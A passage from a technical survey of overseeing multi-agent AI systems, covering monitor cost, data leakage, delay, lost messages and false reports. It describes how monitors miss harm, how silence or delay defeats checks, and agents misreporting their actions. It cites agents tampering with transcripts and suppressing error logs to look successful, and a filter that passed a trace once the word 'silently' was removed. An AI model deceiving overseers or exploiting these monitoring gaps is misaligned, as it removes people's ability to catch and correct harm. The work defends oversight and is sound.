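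The agent and the human in this game also see the same state, so the model has no separate cost for getting the agent's observations to the human. A designer would have to include that cost in $c_{\text{over}}$. If conveying the observations took a long report, fewer reviews would be worthwhile.

The game has the same weakness as sending on request, because even a human who is already overseeing can't stop an agent that goes ahead without asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study what leads an agent to defer when forced intervention is impractical or impossible. They present their method as a complement to external monitoring. A learned habit of asking can reduce how often a monitor has to intervene, but it can't replace a monitor that checks steps the agent considered safe.

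### Auditing only some actions

A program outside the agent can also choose what to inspect, which saves attention without relying on the agent to ask. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, built such a system:

1. The platform copies each agent's actions, reasoning and exchanges with outside resources to a separate log, which agents can't read or edit.
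2. Before an agent acts, a set of cheap, fixed rules checks the proposed action and the agent's earlier records. One kind of rule looks for a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the agent's context and then an attempt to send data out.
3. If a rule matches, a language model reads the task and the agent's recent records, and rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
4. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flag the agent. The system then blocks the action and stops the agent.

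The rules began with a single one that selected every action that could change something or send information out. Another language model then revised the rules and the auditor's instructions in five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms. It kept a revision only if this score rose:

$$J = \text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate} - 0.1 \cdot \frac{C}{C_0}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of tokens per run, and $C_0$ is that number before any revisions. Cutting token use from $C_0$ to zero would therefore count as much as raising the catch rate by ten percentage points.

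Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the auditor.

| Actions audited | Audits per run | Tokens per run | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.15 | 47,800 | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Those the original rule selected | 6.64 | 34,000 | 37.0% | 13.2% |
| Those the revised rules selected | 2.33 | 14,600 | 72.8% | 5.9% |

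The revised system ran about a third as many audits as the original and caught about twice as many harmful runs, though part of this gain may come from the auditor's better instructions. The full audit caught ten harmful runs that the revised system missed. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, and the log recorded only the number of the button or link, not its text. In the other five runs, the auditor read the relevant actions but judged them too mildly to flag the agent.

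Whether the savings justify the missed cases depends on how common harm is. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, and the rates and token counts in the table still hold. For about every 11,500 runs, auditing every action would catch one more harmful run, but it would also use some 380 million more tokens and raise about 680 more false alarms. About one in 80 of the revised system's alarms would be correct, compared with one in 150 for the full audit. The saving in reviewers' time could therefore matter more than the saving in tokens. The score $J$ doesn't reflect this, because it gives a percentage point of false alarm rate the same weight as a percentage point of catch rate, however rare harm is.

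The measured rates are uncertain. On another set of 74 runs, the revisions doubled the false alarm rate, from 12.1% to 24.2%. The model provider's safety filter also refused to process some traces, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. Of the revised system's 59 correct detections, 14 came only from these refusals. Without those 14, the catch rate would still be at least 55.6%. The filter refused one trace because the task called for screenshots to be taken "silently", and accepted it once the researchers removed that word.

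Zhang and colleagues also simulated two multi-agent systems. In one, an outside attacker tried to get a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to get a data store destroyed. The system caught all 20 attacks, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs, and used 82% and 86% fewer tokens than a full audit. The harmless runs were easy cases because the rules selected an action in them only once.

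The sequence rules apply to one agent's trace at a time. In the file-transfer example, they could connect a private file to a public destination only if one agent handled both or a message put both facts in the same trace. A selective monitor for several agents would need rules that work across traces. Otherwise, it would save money by skipping evidence that appears only when the traces are read together. Zhang and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the traces, which was not true of the transcripts from OpenAI's incident.

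### What shared records reveal

Exposing confidential information has the same effect as raising the cost of a message. Suppose B's report costs 0.02 in tokens and reveals a confidential address, which adds an expected loss of 0.1. The total is 0.12, and broadcasting is worthwhile only below 0.09. Sending on request would still be worthwhile, and A would learn a tenth as many addresses as with broadcasting.

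*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data agents pass on without needing to. It used 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and business, in which a lead agent assigns work to others. Each scenario has a store of private facts and a list of those the task requires. Any private fact outside that list counts as a leak if it appears in a message, in shared memory or in the final answer. In one healthcare workflow, an agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

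The table gives the share of runs with at least one leak, from 4,979 runs with five language models.

| Where the private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, several agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these, several agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among agents made the final answers safer but spread more private data inside the system. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that checking only the final answers misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. Such a check would miss about 61% of the runs that leaked.

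These rates measure oversharing, which does not necessarily involve disclosure to outsiders. El Yagoubi and colleagues apply the principle of data minimisation, which limits the use of private data even among trusted parts of one organisation. They cite European, American and Quebec privacy law in support. A message can break this principle without reaching anyone who would misuse it. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

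*Loose Lips* (2026) objects that benchmarks of this kind test whether someone can extract private data, not whether cooperative agents with a memory reveal it by accident. The objection is only partly fair to AgentLeak, which includes scenarios without an attacker. *Topology Matters* (2025) makes the spread of private data easy to trace by giving it to only one agent at the start, so any that appears elsewhere must have come from that agent. An attacking agent tries to obtain the data while the others work on an ordinary task, under six layouts of who can message whom.

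A monitor channel that copies every message also copies the private data in it. AgentLeak's rules restrict private data in logs even when agents need that data elsewhere, so a complete log kept for oversight could count as a leak. Combining logs can reveal even more private information. Agent A's log might show that a file contains medical records, and agent B's log might show that the file was sent to a certain employer. Together, they show whose medical records the employer received. A monitor needs that information to detect the harm, but a thief would want it too.

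### Reducing exposure without losing the evidence

Filters at the edge of a system don't solve this problem, because they check what reaches the user and not what agents send each other. El Yagoubi and colleagues note that agents often disregard instructions to respect privacy when they coordinate, and report that existing defences can't protect internal messages without reducing task completion. According to *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), most defences filter text, clean up shared memory or restrict access, and none of these guarantees a limit on how much can leak through a chain of agents. The paper proposes training agents to leak less instead.

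Access limits can restrict each recipient to what its job requires. In the file-transfer example, A needs to know only whether the destination is public. An automated monitor needs a yes or no from each agent and a transfer number that links the two answers, but not the salaries in the file. Investigators need a file's contents to find out why A misjudged it, but only for the few transfers they are investigating. The platform could keep the originals encrypted and release them only after an alarm, with a record of who opened them. But a monitor that receives only A's yes or no can't detect A's mistakes, so it would still need to open a random sample of the originals.

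Redaction removes private details from a message before it is passed on. Wang and colleagues describe CapChain, a system that checks messages between agents against rules about which facts may be used for which purposes. It removes the fields that break the rules and records each decision. They caution that the number of redactions doesn't show how much leakage the system prevented. Redaction can destroy evidence. If a filter replaced every outside address with the word "address", it would protect the recipients' privacy but hide whether a destination was public. A label such as "public address" would preserve that information for the monitor.

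Deleting records after a fixed period limits how much a thief could steal, but some investigations start late. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face more than two months after the agents left their first unauthorised notes, so a 30-day limit would have erased the evidence of how the behaviour began. A platform could delete the contents of messages early and keep their times, senders, recipients and task numbers for longer. Investigators could then still see who messaged whom, though Wijk and colleagues needed the full transcripts to understand what the messages meant.

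## What do delays and lost messages do to oversight?

Even if the records are complete, they may reach the overseer too late to be useful. An alarm can arrive after the harm has happened, an observation can describe a state that has since changed, and records from several agents can arrive in the wrong order. Networks also lose messages, and an overseer who receives nothing may not know whether anything was sent.

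### Alarms that come after the harm

Suppose that file transfers take a random time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 10 seconds, and that a monitor can stop a transfer only while it is running. Let $d$ be the total delay in seconds between the start of the transfer and the moment a stop command takes effect. It covers sending both agents' observations, matching and judging them, and sending the command. The share of harmful transfers that the monitor can still stop is

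$$P(T > d) = e^{-d/10}.$$

A perfect monitor could stop about 90% of harmful transfers with a delay of one second, 61% with five seconds and 37% with ten. A person who needs a minute to respond could stop only about 0.2%. A fast monitor can prevent more harm than a slower, more accurate one. For example, a simple check that catches 80% of harmful transfers and takes one second prevents 72% of them, while a perfect monitor that takes five seconds prevents 61%.

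The harm from a delay also depends on how much transfer times vary. If every transfer took exactly 10 seconds, a five-second delay would not let any of them finish. If the times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, nearly a tenth of transfers would finish within the first second. Even a transfer that is stopped may have sent part of the file.

The platform could instead hold every transfer until the monitor clears it. If the monitor judges correctly, this would stop every harmful transfer, but a five-second delay would make every transfer take five seconds longer. Holding only transfers of private files would give the same protection, because every harmful transfer involves a private file. This would delay one transfer in ten, so the average added wait would fall to half a second.

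If the platform holds only private files, it relies on Agent A to recognise them. Suppose A mistakes 5% of private files for harmless ones, while the monitor reads the files itself and judges them correctly. The misjudged files go out at once, and 39% of the harmful transfers among them finish before the monitor can stop them. About 2% of all harmful transfers would then get through, compared with 39% if the platform held nothing.

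### Decisions based on old observations

The longer the platform holds a file, the more likely it is that the report about the file's destination is out of date. If someone changes the destination's settings at random, once every 1,000 seconds on average, there is a 0.5% chance that they have changed since a five-second-old report and a 45% chance that they have changed since a ten-minute-old one. The platform can avoid most of this risk by checking the destination again just before it releases the file.

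Agents that can't check again have to estimate the present from old reports. The control theorist Witsenhausen proposed a model of this, in which every agent shares each observation and action after a fixed delay of $\delta$ steps. At step $t$, all agents have the shared record

$$c^t = (o^0, \dots, o^{t-\delta},\ a^0, \dots, a^{t-\delta}),$$

and agent $i$ also has $m_i^t$, its own observations and actions since then, including its current observation. Witsenhausen claimed that agents lose nothing by replacing the ever-growing shared record with a probability distribution that doesn't depend on how the agents choose their actions. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2011), in *Optimal Control Strategies in Delayed Sharing Information Structures*, recount that Varaiya and Walrand proved this for a delay of one step and disproved it for longer delays.

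Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, prove a version that holds for any fixed delay. If there are finitely many states, observations, actions and steps, some optimal set of policies has the form

$$a_i^t = g_i^t(m_i^t, B^t), \qquad B^t(s, m_1, \dots, m_n) = P(s^t = s,\ m_1^t = m_1, \dots, m_n^t = m_n \mid c^t),$$

where the probability takes into account the policies the team has followed so far. Each agent can therefore combine its own recent information with a shared estimate of two things: the current state, and what every agent has recently seen and done.

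The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that has only the shared record. The coordinator doesn't know what an agent has just seen, so it can't choose the agent's action, but it can choose a rule for the agent to follow, such as "hold the file if it is private". Since every agent has the shared record, each can work out these rules for itself, and the team doesn't need a real coordinator. Planning is also easier: in an example with two agents and only yes-or-no values, the planner has to compare 32 pairs of rules instead of 256 pairs of full strategies.

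A monitor with a delayed channel is in the coordinator's position. Commands based on its latest records may no longer fit the situation, but it can give agents or their shields rules in advance to apply to whatever they observe. To estimate what has happened since its latest record, the monitor also has to know how the agents make decisions. Nayyar and colleagues show that it needs this knowledge only for the steps it hasn't yet seen. Even that is hard with language-model agents, because nobody can write down their policies exactly.

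The theory also assumes that the delay is fixed and that every message arrives intact. *Optimal Two Player LQR State Feedback With Varying Delay* (2014) argues that real networks have varying delays and drop messages, so designers who assume a fixed delay have to plan for the worst case.

### How much delay a controller can tolerate

Tripakis (2004), in *Decentralized control of discrete-event Systems With bounded or Unbounded Delay communication*, measures delay in events instead of seconds. Two controllers see different events and exchange messages. With a delay bounded by $k$, at most $k$ events can happen between sending and receiving a message. With an unbounded delay, any number can. Let $CC$ be the set of control problems that a single controller can solve, $DCC_k$ the set that two controllers can solve with delay bound $k$, $DCUC$ the set they can solve with unbounded delay, and $DC$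 the set they can solve without messages. Then

$$CC \supset DCC_1 \supset DCC_2 \supset \dots \supset DCUC \supset DC,$$

and every inclusion is strict. For every $k$, then, some problem is solvable when messages are up to $k$ events late but not when they can be $k+1$ events late. Even messages with no limit on their delay are sometimes better than none.

Controllers designed for a long delay also work with a shorter one, so an overseer can safely design for a pessimistic bound. This can fail if the controllers also have to guarantee that the system never gets stuck. Tripakis proves that no program can decide in general whether suitable controllers exist if delays are unbounded or there are no messages. Tripakis also proves that a related problem, detecting bad runs, is decidable when the delay is bounded. Solving it may still take a long time. According to *Distributed Supervisory Control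 of Discrete-Event Systems with Communication Delay* (2012), Xu and Kumar's test of whether a delay changes a controlled system's behaviour takes time exponential in the delay.

A busier system needs a faster channel if delay is measured by the number of events that occur during it. In a five-second delay, one agent acting once a second produces five events, and a thousand such agents produce 5,000.

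### Local monitors that exchange partial results

Engineers call the checking of a running system against a formal rule runtime verification. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, designed a version for systems such as cars, where sending every sensor reading to one place would overload the network. A local monitor sits at each component, and all of them start with the same rule, written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or next. At each step, a local monitor:

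1. adds any formulas it has received from other monitors to its own;
2. fills in the parts it can check at its own component;
3. turns each part it can't check into a question about the past, such as "was the destination public one step ago?";
4. sends the remaining formula to the monitor that can answer the most urgent question.

The monitor reports a verdict when the formula reduces to "true" or "false". In the file-transfer example, A's monitor would query B's monitor about the destination of a private file. B's monitor would look up the destination in its memory and could raise the alarm one step later. For a harmless file, A's monitor could reach a verdict alone.

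Until then the verdict is "?", which can have two causes. The run so far may not determine whether the rule will be kept or broken, so even a monitor that sees everything would have to wait. Or another component may already have the information needed to decide.

Bauer and Falcone prove that whenever a local monitor reports "true" or "false", a central monitor with access to all the events would report the same. If the central monitor would reach a verdict at some step, a local monitor reaches it at most $n$ steps later, where $n$ is the number of components. In an example with three components, the monitors have to detect when three events happen together. The events do so at step 1, and a monitor reports it at step 3.

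On 1,000 random formulas, the local monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as a central design and took 5–19% more steps to reach a verdict. But their messages contain formulas, which can grow, and the limit on the lag holds only if every message arrives by the next step. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) allows for clocks that are slightly out of sync, but still assumes that no message is lost.

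### Records in the wrong order

If messages can take arbitrarily long and monitors can crash, some rules become impossible to check. Castañeda and Rodríguez (2025), in *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems*, study monitors that must each reach a verdict without waiting for the others, which may have crashed. They prove, roughly, that such monitors can decide only properties that don't depend on the real-time order of events at different places. They therefore can't decide whether approval came before payment if the two happened at different places.

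This result still holds if monitors can give extra verdicts such as "maybe". Extra verdicts do help in easier settings, where earlier work assigned each property an alternation number, $k$. If the system's state doesn't change during the check, $k+1$ different verdicts are enough. If the state changes only after the monitors have finished checking it, $2k+4$ verdicts are enough.

Timestamps restore part of what is lost. Castañeda and Rodríguez consider linearizability, a standard rule that each operation on shared data must appear to take effect at one moment between its start and its end. If the system must timestamp its responses, monitors can check this rule in a weaker sense. They may raise an alarm about a correct run, but only if they can prove that the system can produce an incorrect one. An overseer can probably tolerate these false alarms, because each one reveals a real fault in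 the system.

Learned agents can often ignore the order of messages. In *CoDe* (2025), agents discard any message that is older than the latest one they have received. This suits an agent that needs only its partner's current plan, but a monitor that did the same could discard a late message that proves a violation.

### When evidence may be missing

Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, ask what a monitor can conclude if an attacker can delay or suppress records but can't forge them. They define three desirable properties:

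- A monitor is sound if it never gives an all-clear when there is a violation and never reports a violation when there is none.
- It is decisive if it never answers "unknown".
- It is available if it answers by every deadline.

The theorem concerns violations that a finite set of events can prove and no later event can disprove. If the proof needs events from at least two agents, and messages can be delayed for any length of time, no monitor can be sound, decisive and available at the same time.

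In the file-transfer example, Agent B could send fewer messages by reporting only public destinations. If the monitor then sees a private file and receives no report from B, either the destination isn't public or the network lost B's report. The monitor has the same evidence in both cases, so any definite answer is wrong in one of them. It can safely treat B's silence as information only if the channel delivers every report within a known time.

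Kekatos and colleagues' protocol lets the monitor answer "unknown" and gives it ways to tell when it has to:

- Each agent numbers its records. If records 7 and 9 arrive without record 8, the monitor can tell that one is missing or still on its way.
- The loss of an agent's last record leaves no gap, so each agent also sends a regular summary with the time and the number of its latest record.
- If a summary doesn't arrive in time by the monitor's own clock, the monitor marks that agent's records as unavailable.
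- Each all-clear covers only the period for which the monitor has every agent's records.

They tested it on a simulated surveillance team of four robots whose plans came from a language model. Across nine violations, separate guardrails on each robot gave nine false all-clears, a central monitor that didn't check for missing records gave three, and the protocol gave none. The next table shows the results when they varied what the robots sent. The false all-clears and "unknown" answers are out of all scored verdicts.

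| What each robot sends | Bytes per period | False all-clears | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records and the summary | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the records and the summary | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| The summary only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| All records, no summary | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Dropping the summary reduced the data by less than 7% and led to 25 false all-clears. Dropping records instead left the monitor unable to detect the violation, but at least it didn't give a false all-clear.

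Resending lost messages turns a loss into a delay, which can be small. When a link dropped 10% of messages, the median time to process a record rose from 3.7 to 42 milliseconds, and no records were missing at the end. But an agent can resend only the records it has kept. When Kekatos and colleagues destroyed a relay station and the records it held, the monitor could resolve its verdict only if the robots had kept their copies until the monitor itself confirmed receipt.

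Agents that leave the team pose another problem, because silence can mean either that an agent has finished its work or that an attacker has cut it off. In one set of tests, treating silent robots as departed caused 24 false all-clears, while treating them as still present left 27 verdicts open even though the robots' departure had already settled them. Numbered records of which robots joined and left avoided both errors. This matters for teams of language models because their subagents start and finish all the time.

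The tests were small, and their timing was partly simulated. The protocol also relies on agents to record their own actions truthfully, and some of OpenAI's agents did not do so.

### How learned agents cope with a poor channel

Learned agents often perform surprisingly well when messages are lost or delayed. *HALight* (2026) trained agents to control traffic lights using information from neighbouring junctions. Communication was perfect during training. When up to 50% of messages were then dropped, or messages were delayed by up to five steps, average travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), teams of four robots had to reach their goals without colliding. Their success rate fell gradually as more messages were lost. In the run that the paper illustrates at 95%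 loss, only one robot completed its task.

We can infer little from these results about a monitor channel. A traffic light that loses a neighbour's message can still do most of its job with data from its own junction, but a monitor that loses B's report can't infer the destination from A's. If the network independently loses 10% of each agent's reports and nobody resends them, the monitor gets both reports for only 81% of transfers. If a violation shows up only when the records of ten agents are combined, the monitor would have all ten about 35% of the time.

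More sharing can also make a channel worse. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) models a shared network in which the probability of losing a message grows with the number $n$ of agents that send at once:

$$P(\text{drop}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.1$, a message is lost 10% of the time when one agent sends and 65% of the time when ten do. On average, about 3.5 messages arrive with ten senders, but only about 2.4 arrive with twenty, because beyond ten senders each additional message reduces the total that gets through. A monitor channel on the same network would also lose more messages as more agents sent, unless it had reserved capacity.

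Designers can prepare agents for delays and lost messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) lists methods that drop messages at random during training, store earlier messages to fill gaps, or teach agents how long to wait for one another. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) tests delay, loss, stale observations and other faults separately and finds that performance declines differently under each, so an agent that tolerates lost messages may still handle old ones badly.

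### What to do when the channel is silent

An agent needs a rule for what to do when it can't reach its peers or its monitor. Suppose B's reports stop arriving. As before, a harmful transfer causes a loss of 100 and a needless refusal causes a loss of 1. Let $w$ be the loss from delaying a harmless transfer until the channel is back. This loss grows with the length of the outage.

| Rule during the outage | Effect on 100 transfers | Average loss per transfer |
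|---|---|---|
| Carry on as if no destination were public | 1 harmful transfer goes out | 1.00 |
| Stop | 99 harmless transfers fail | 0.99, plus all other work |
| Continue under a local shield | Agent A refuses 10 private files, 9 of them needlessly | 0.09 |
| Hold only irreversible actions | All 100 wait, while other work continues | $0.99w$ |

The local shield is better than holding all transfers unless the loss from waiting, $w$, is less than about an eleventh of the loss from a refusal. If A again misjudges 5% of private files, the shield's average loss rises to about 0.14, so holding everything is better when $w$ is below about 0.14. Combining the two methods can reduce the loss further, to $0.09w$ if A holds private files instead of refusing them and makes no mistakes.

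Stopping during an outage is the simplest rule, but it isn't always safe. In the line of cars that Brorholt and colleagues studied, a car at its top speed of 20 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, needs ten seconds and 100 metres to stop, and the car behind has to react in time. The cars' local shields work without messages, so they still protect the cars when communication fails. In an office, where nobody has the complete model that such a shield needs, holding irreversible actions is more practical. Agents can keep reading and drafting while payments, deletions and outgoing messages wait. Someone has to decide beforehand which actions are irreversible, and work that depends on a held action will stall.

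The rule also affects what an attacker can gain by blocking the channel. The attacker can shut the company down if agents stop, or switch off oversight if they carry on as usual. An agent might also cause an outage itself, as OpenAI's agents did when their heavy use crashed the shared package service. It therefore seems wise never to let an agent do more during an outage than it could under supervision.

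Designers also have to choose how long a silence must last before the rule applies. Suppose an agent and its monitor exchange a signal every second and the network loses 10% of the signals at random. If the rule applied after one missing signal, it would interrupt the agent needlessly every ten seconds on average. If it applied after three missing signals in a row, it would do so about every 18 minutes, and after five, about every 31 hours. But each extra second of waiting lets the agent work unsupervised for another second, and nearly a tenth of the file transfers would finish in that time.

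An agent that continues during an outage should keep its records and send them once the channel is back, but its storage may fill up before then. Kekatos and colleagues point out that the system can either silently discard old records or openly refuse new ones, and that only refusal preserves the numbering that reveals gaps. If agents may act only when they can record the action, they must stop when storage is full, so the amount of storage limits how much they can do before an overseer can check their actions.

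## How far can overseers trust observations that may be noisy or false?

Reports that arrive on time can still be wrong. In the file-transfer example, suppose that for every transfer, Agent A reports whether the file is private and Agent B reports whether the destination is public. Each yes-or-no report has a 5% chance of being wrong, whether the true answer is yes or no, and the two agents' errors are independent. The monitor raises an alarm when both agents report yes.

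It catches a harmful transfer only if both reports are right, so its catch rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Its precision depends on how often it raises an alarm at all. A answers yes for 95% of private files and, by mistake, for 5% of the others:

$$0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.14.$$

B also answers yes for 14% of transfers, so both answer yes for 0.14 × 0.14 = 1.96% of transfers. The harmful transfers that the monitor catches make up 1% × 0.9025, or about 0.90%, of all transfers, so its precision is 0.90/1.96, or about 46%. In 10,000 transfers, it would raise 196 alarms, 106 of them false. About 86 of the false alarms would involve only one wrong report, because the transfer really did involve either a private file or a public destination.

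Now suppose each agent makes three independent reports and the monitor goes with the majority. The majority is wrong if two or three of the reports are:

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725.$$

The catch rate rises to 0.99275², or about 98.6%. Each agent's majority answer is yes for 0.1 × 0.99275 + 0.9 × 0.00725 = 10.58% of transfers, so the monitor raises an alarm for 1.12% of them. Precision is 0.986/1.12, or about 88%.

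The monitor could avoid most of the extra messages by asking each agent for two more reports only after an alarm. It would keep the alarm if most of each agent's reports were still yes.

| Method | Messages per transfer | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report from each agent | 2 | 90.3% | 46% |
| Three reports from each agent | 6 | 98.6% | 88% |
| Two more from each agent after an alarm | 2.1 | 89.8% | 91% |

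Rechecking alarms is a cheap way to remove false ones, but it can't recover a harmful transfer that the monitor missed at the start.

### When repetition does not help

These gains depend on independent errors. Suppose instead that A misreads the same 4% of files every time, perhaps because they are poor scans, and that B likewise misreads the same 4% of destinations. Each agent also makes enough random errors to bring its total error rate to 5%. Taking the majority of three reports then reduces each agent's error rate only to about 4%. The monitor catches 92% of harmful transfers with a precision of 53%, so tripling the messages brings little benefit.

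If B lies by reporting every public destination as not public, the monitor catches nothing, however often it asks. B could also lie about only one address in a thousand. Its reports would then be 99.9% accurate if the agents used all addresses equally often, so a good overall record is weak evidence about any particular address.

The monitor therefore needs another source for the same fact. Suppose three agents can see each destination and report directly to the monitor. If one lies and the other two are always right, the majority is right. In general, $2f+1$ observers are enough to outvote $f$ liars if the honest ones make no mistakes. If honest observers are wrong 5% of the time, one liar among three can make the majority wrong in 9.75% of cases, which is worse than relying on a single honest agent. With five observers and one liar, the figure drops to 1.4%.

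### Agreement without a trusted centre

Agents without a monitor they all trust may need to agree on a common record themselves. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that if messages are unsigned and up to $f$ members may be faulty, a group needs more than $3f$ members to guarantee agreement, so it needs at least four to tolerate one faulty member.

To see why three are too few, suppose C tells A that a destination is public, and B tells A that C said it was not public. If B is lying, A should accept C's report. If C told them different things, A and B should at least settle on the same answer. A can't tell these cases apart, so it has to accept "public" in both. But in the second case, B hears "not public" from C and "public" from A, so by the same reasoning it accepts "not public", and the two honest members disagree.

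The result assumes that messages arrive unaltered within a known time, that recipients know who sent them, and that a faulty member may do anything, including telling different members different things. Under the same timing assumptions, the $3f$ limit no longer applies if members can sign messages with signatures that nobody can forge, because A and B can then show each other what C signed.

Agreement doesn't make a report true. If only B can see destinations, every member of a large group can agree on B's false report. The number $f$ also has to include every member that fails at once, which could be the whole team if all members run on the same model.

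### Connected vehicles

Overlapping views have been measured among vehicles that share what they detect. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026) describes the European standard for the messages they send. A vehicle broadcasts its own position and movement every 0.1 to 1 second, along with a list of objects it has detected. Each object has an identifier, a type and a position, and may have a speed, an age and a confidence level. A vehicle can therefore report a pedestrian whom another driver cannot see.

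By the figures in their model, a message that lists ten objects and includes the full security certificate is 419 bytes long. The certificate, which a vehicle sends once a second, takes up 231 of those bytes, and each object takes up 13. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the message is true. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* that an attacker who controls a vehicle can change its data before the vehicle applies the message protection.

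In one defence against fabricated observations, each vehicle shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown. A receiver looks for areas that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied, then checks the detected objects against the combined map. An object in free space is suspicious, and so is a moving occupied area with no detected object. In simulated traffic, the defence detected 91.5% of fabrications with a false alarm rate of 3%. It needs at least one honest vehicle that can see the area in question.

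Other defences estimate how trustworthy each vehicle is. If a vehicle gets one score for all its reports, it can hide an approaching car and keep the score high by reporting everything else correctly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, designed a system called SABER to prevent this:

1. SABER keeps a general trust score for each vehicle.
2. For each vehicle and each nearby object, it looks for repeated contradictions, such as a vehicle that claims a clear view of a place but omits an object there.
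3. If contradictions accumulate, it compares the vehicle's reports about that object with the other vehicles' evidence. If that evidence gives a probability $q$ that the object exists, reporting the object scores $q$ and omitting it scores $1-q$. The comparison counts for more when $q$ is close to 0 or 1.
4. The vehicle's overall trust can't exceed its lowest score for any object under examination.

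The table compares SABER with MATE, an earlier system that pools the evidence about all objects. In simulated sensor data, one of three to five vehicles hid or invented a single object for ten frames. The catch rate is the share of attackers that were caught, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest vehicles that were wrongly flagged.

| What vehicles share | Attack | MATE: catch rate; false alarms | SABER: catch rate; false alarms |
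|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of objects | Hidden object | 97.2%; 14.5% | 90.3%; 3.5% |
| Lists of objects | Invented object | 11.4%; 10.1% | 100%; 5.6% |
| Processed sensor data | Hidden object | 94.7%; 26.0% | 85.9%; 1.3% |
| Processed sensor data | Invented object | 34.3%; 20.7% | 87.6%; 1.4% |

MATE did badly on invented objects partly because the attacker's own reports supported the object's existence. When Liu and colleagues let SABER also count the suspect's reports, its catch rate for object lists fell from 90.3% to 5.5% for hidden objects and from 100% to zero for invented ones. Part of the drop came from keeping the alarm threshold fixed, but even with an adjusted threshold, this version raised more false alarms than the original SABER when both had to catch at least 90% of attackers. Making MATE more sensitive by quadrupling its penalties didn't solve the problem either. It still caught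 only 35.6% of vehicles that added an invented object to their lists, and it flagged 32% of honest vehicles.

SABER can miss attacks that last only a frame or two, or that keep switching between objects. If only one honest vehicle can see the disputed place, it may be impossible to tell whether that vehicle or the attacker is lying. In the test of hidden objects in shared lists, SABER flagged 1.5% of vehicles before any attack began. If SABER performed as it did in this test and one vehicle in 1,000 were an attacker, about one alarm in 18 would be right.

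SABER also assumes that the vehicle doing the checking is trustworthy. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, because an attacker can interfere with that vehicle's own sensor. It uses time as the second source, comparing the objects detected in consecutive frames. On a scale from 0 to 1, their similarity is about 0.8 in normal traffic but rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack.

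Their method splits the vehicles into two groups in each frame and compares what each group detects with the last frame it accepted as sound. A group passes if it contains no attacker. If the groups are random, each of $k$ attackers has an even chance of being outside a given group, so the group passes with a probability of about $2^{-k}$. If a quarter of the checks pass, there are probably two attackers, and they are probably the vehicles that almost never belong to a passing group. The method needed 2.5 checks per frame on average and restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack. Unlike a vote, it can work even when most of the vehicles are attackers, but it assumes that the first frame is correct, so an attack already under way could become the standard for later frames.

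All these defences use time or overlapping views, and overlap also takes up bandwidth. Todisco and colleagues report that vehicles in dense traffic repeat nearly the same objects, so researchers have studied ways to omit duplicates. A 2026 draft of the European standard prioritises the objects with the most valuable information. But when a receiver is checking a report, a duplicate from another vehicle may be the most useful message it gets.

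### Why training can reward misleading reports

False reports can come from ordinary training as well as from attackers. Many language models learn from human feedback. People compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training makes the preferred behaviour more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens if these people see only part of what the model did.

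Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and $O(s)$ what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator has a belief $B$ about what probably happened, so the value they assign is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

Training then favours behaviour with a high average $G_{\text{obs}}$, even if its average $G$ is low.

In their main example, an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that success is worth 3, failure −5, and skipping the installation 0, and that an attempt succeeds half the time. An attempt is then worth −1 on average, so the agent should skip it. But the agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves an empty log, just like a skipped installation. The user thinks 10% of empty logs hide a failure and therefore values an empty log at −0.5.

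| Behaviour | True average value | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Try, and show any error | −1 | −1 |
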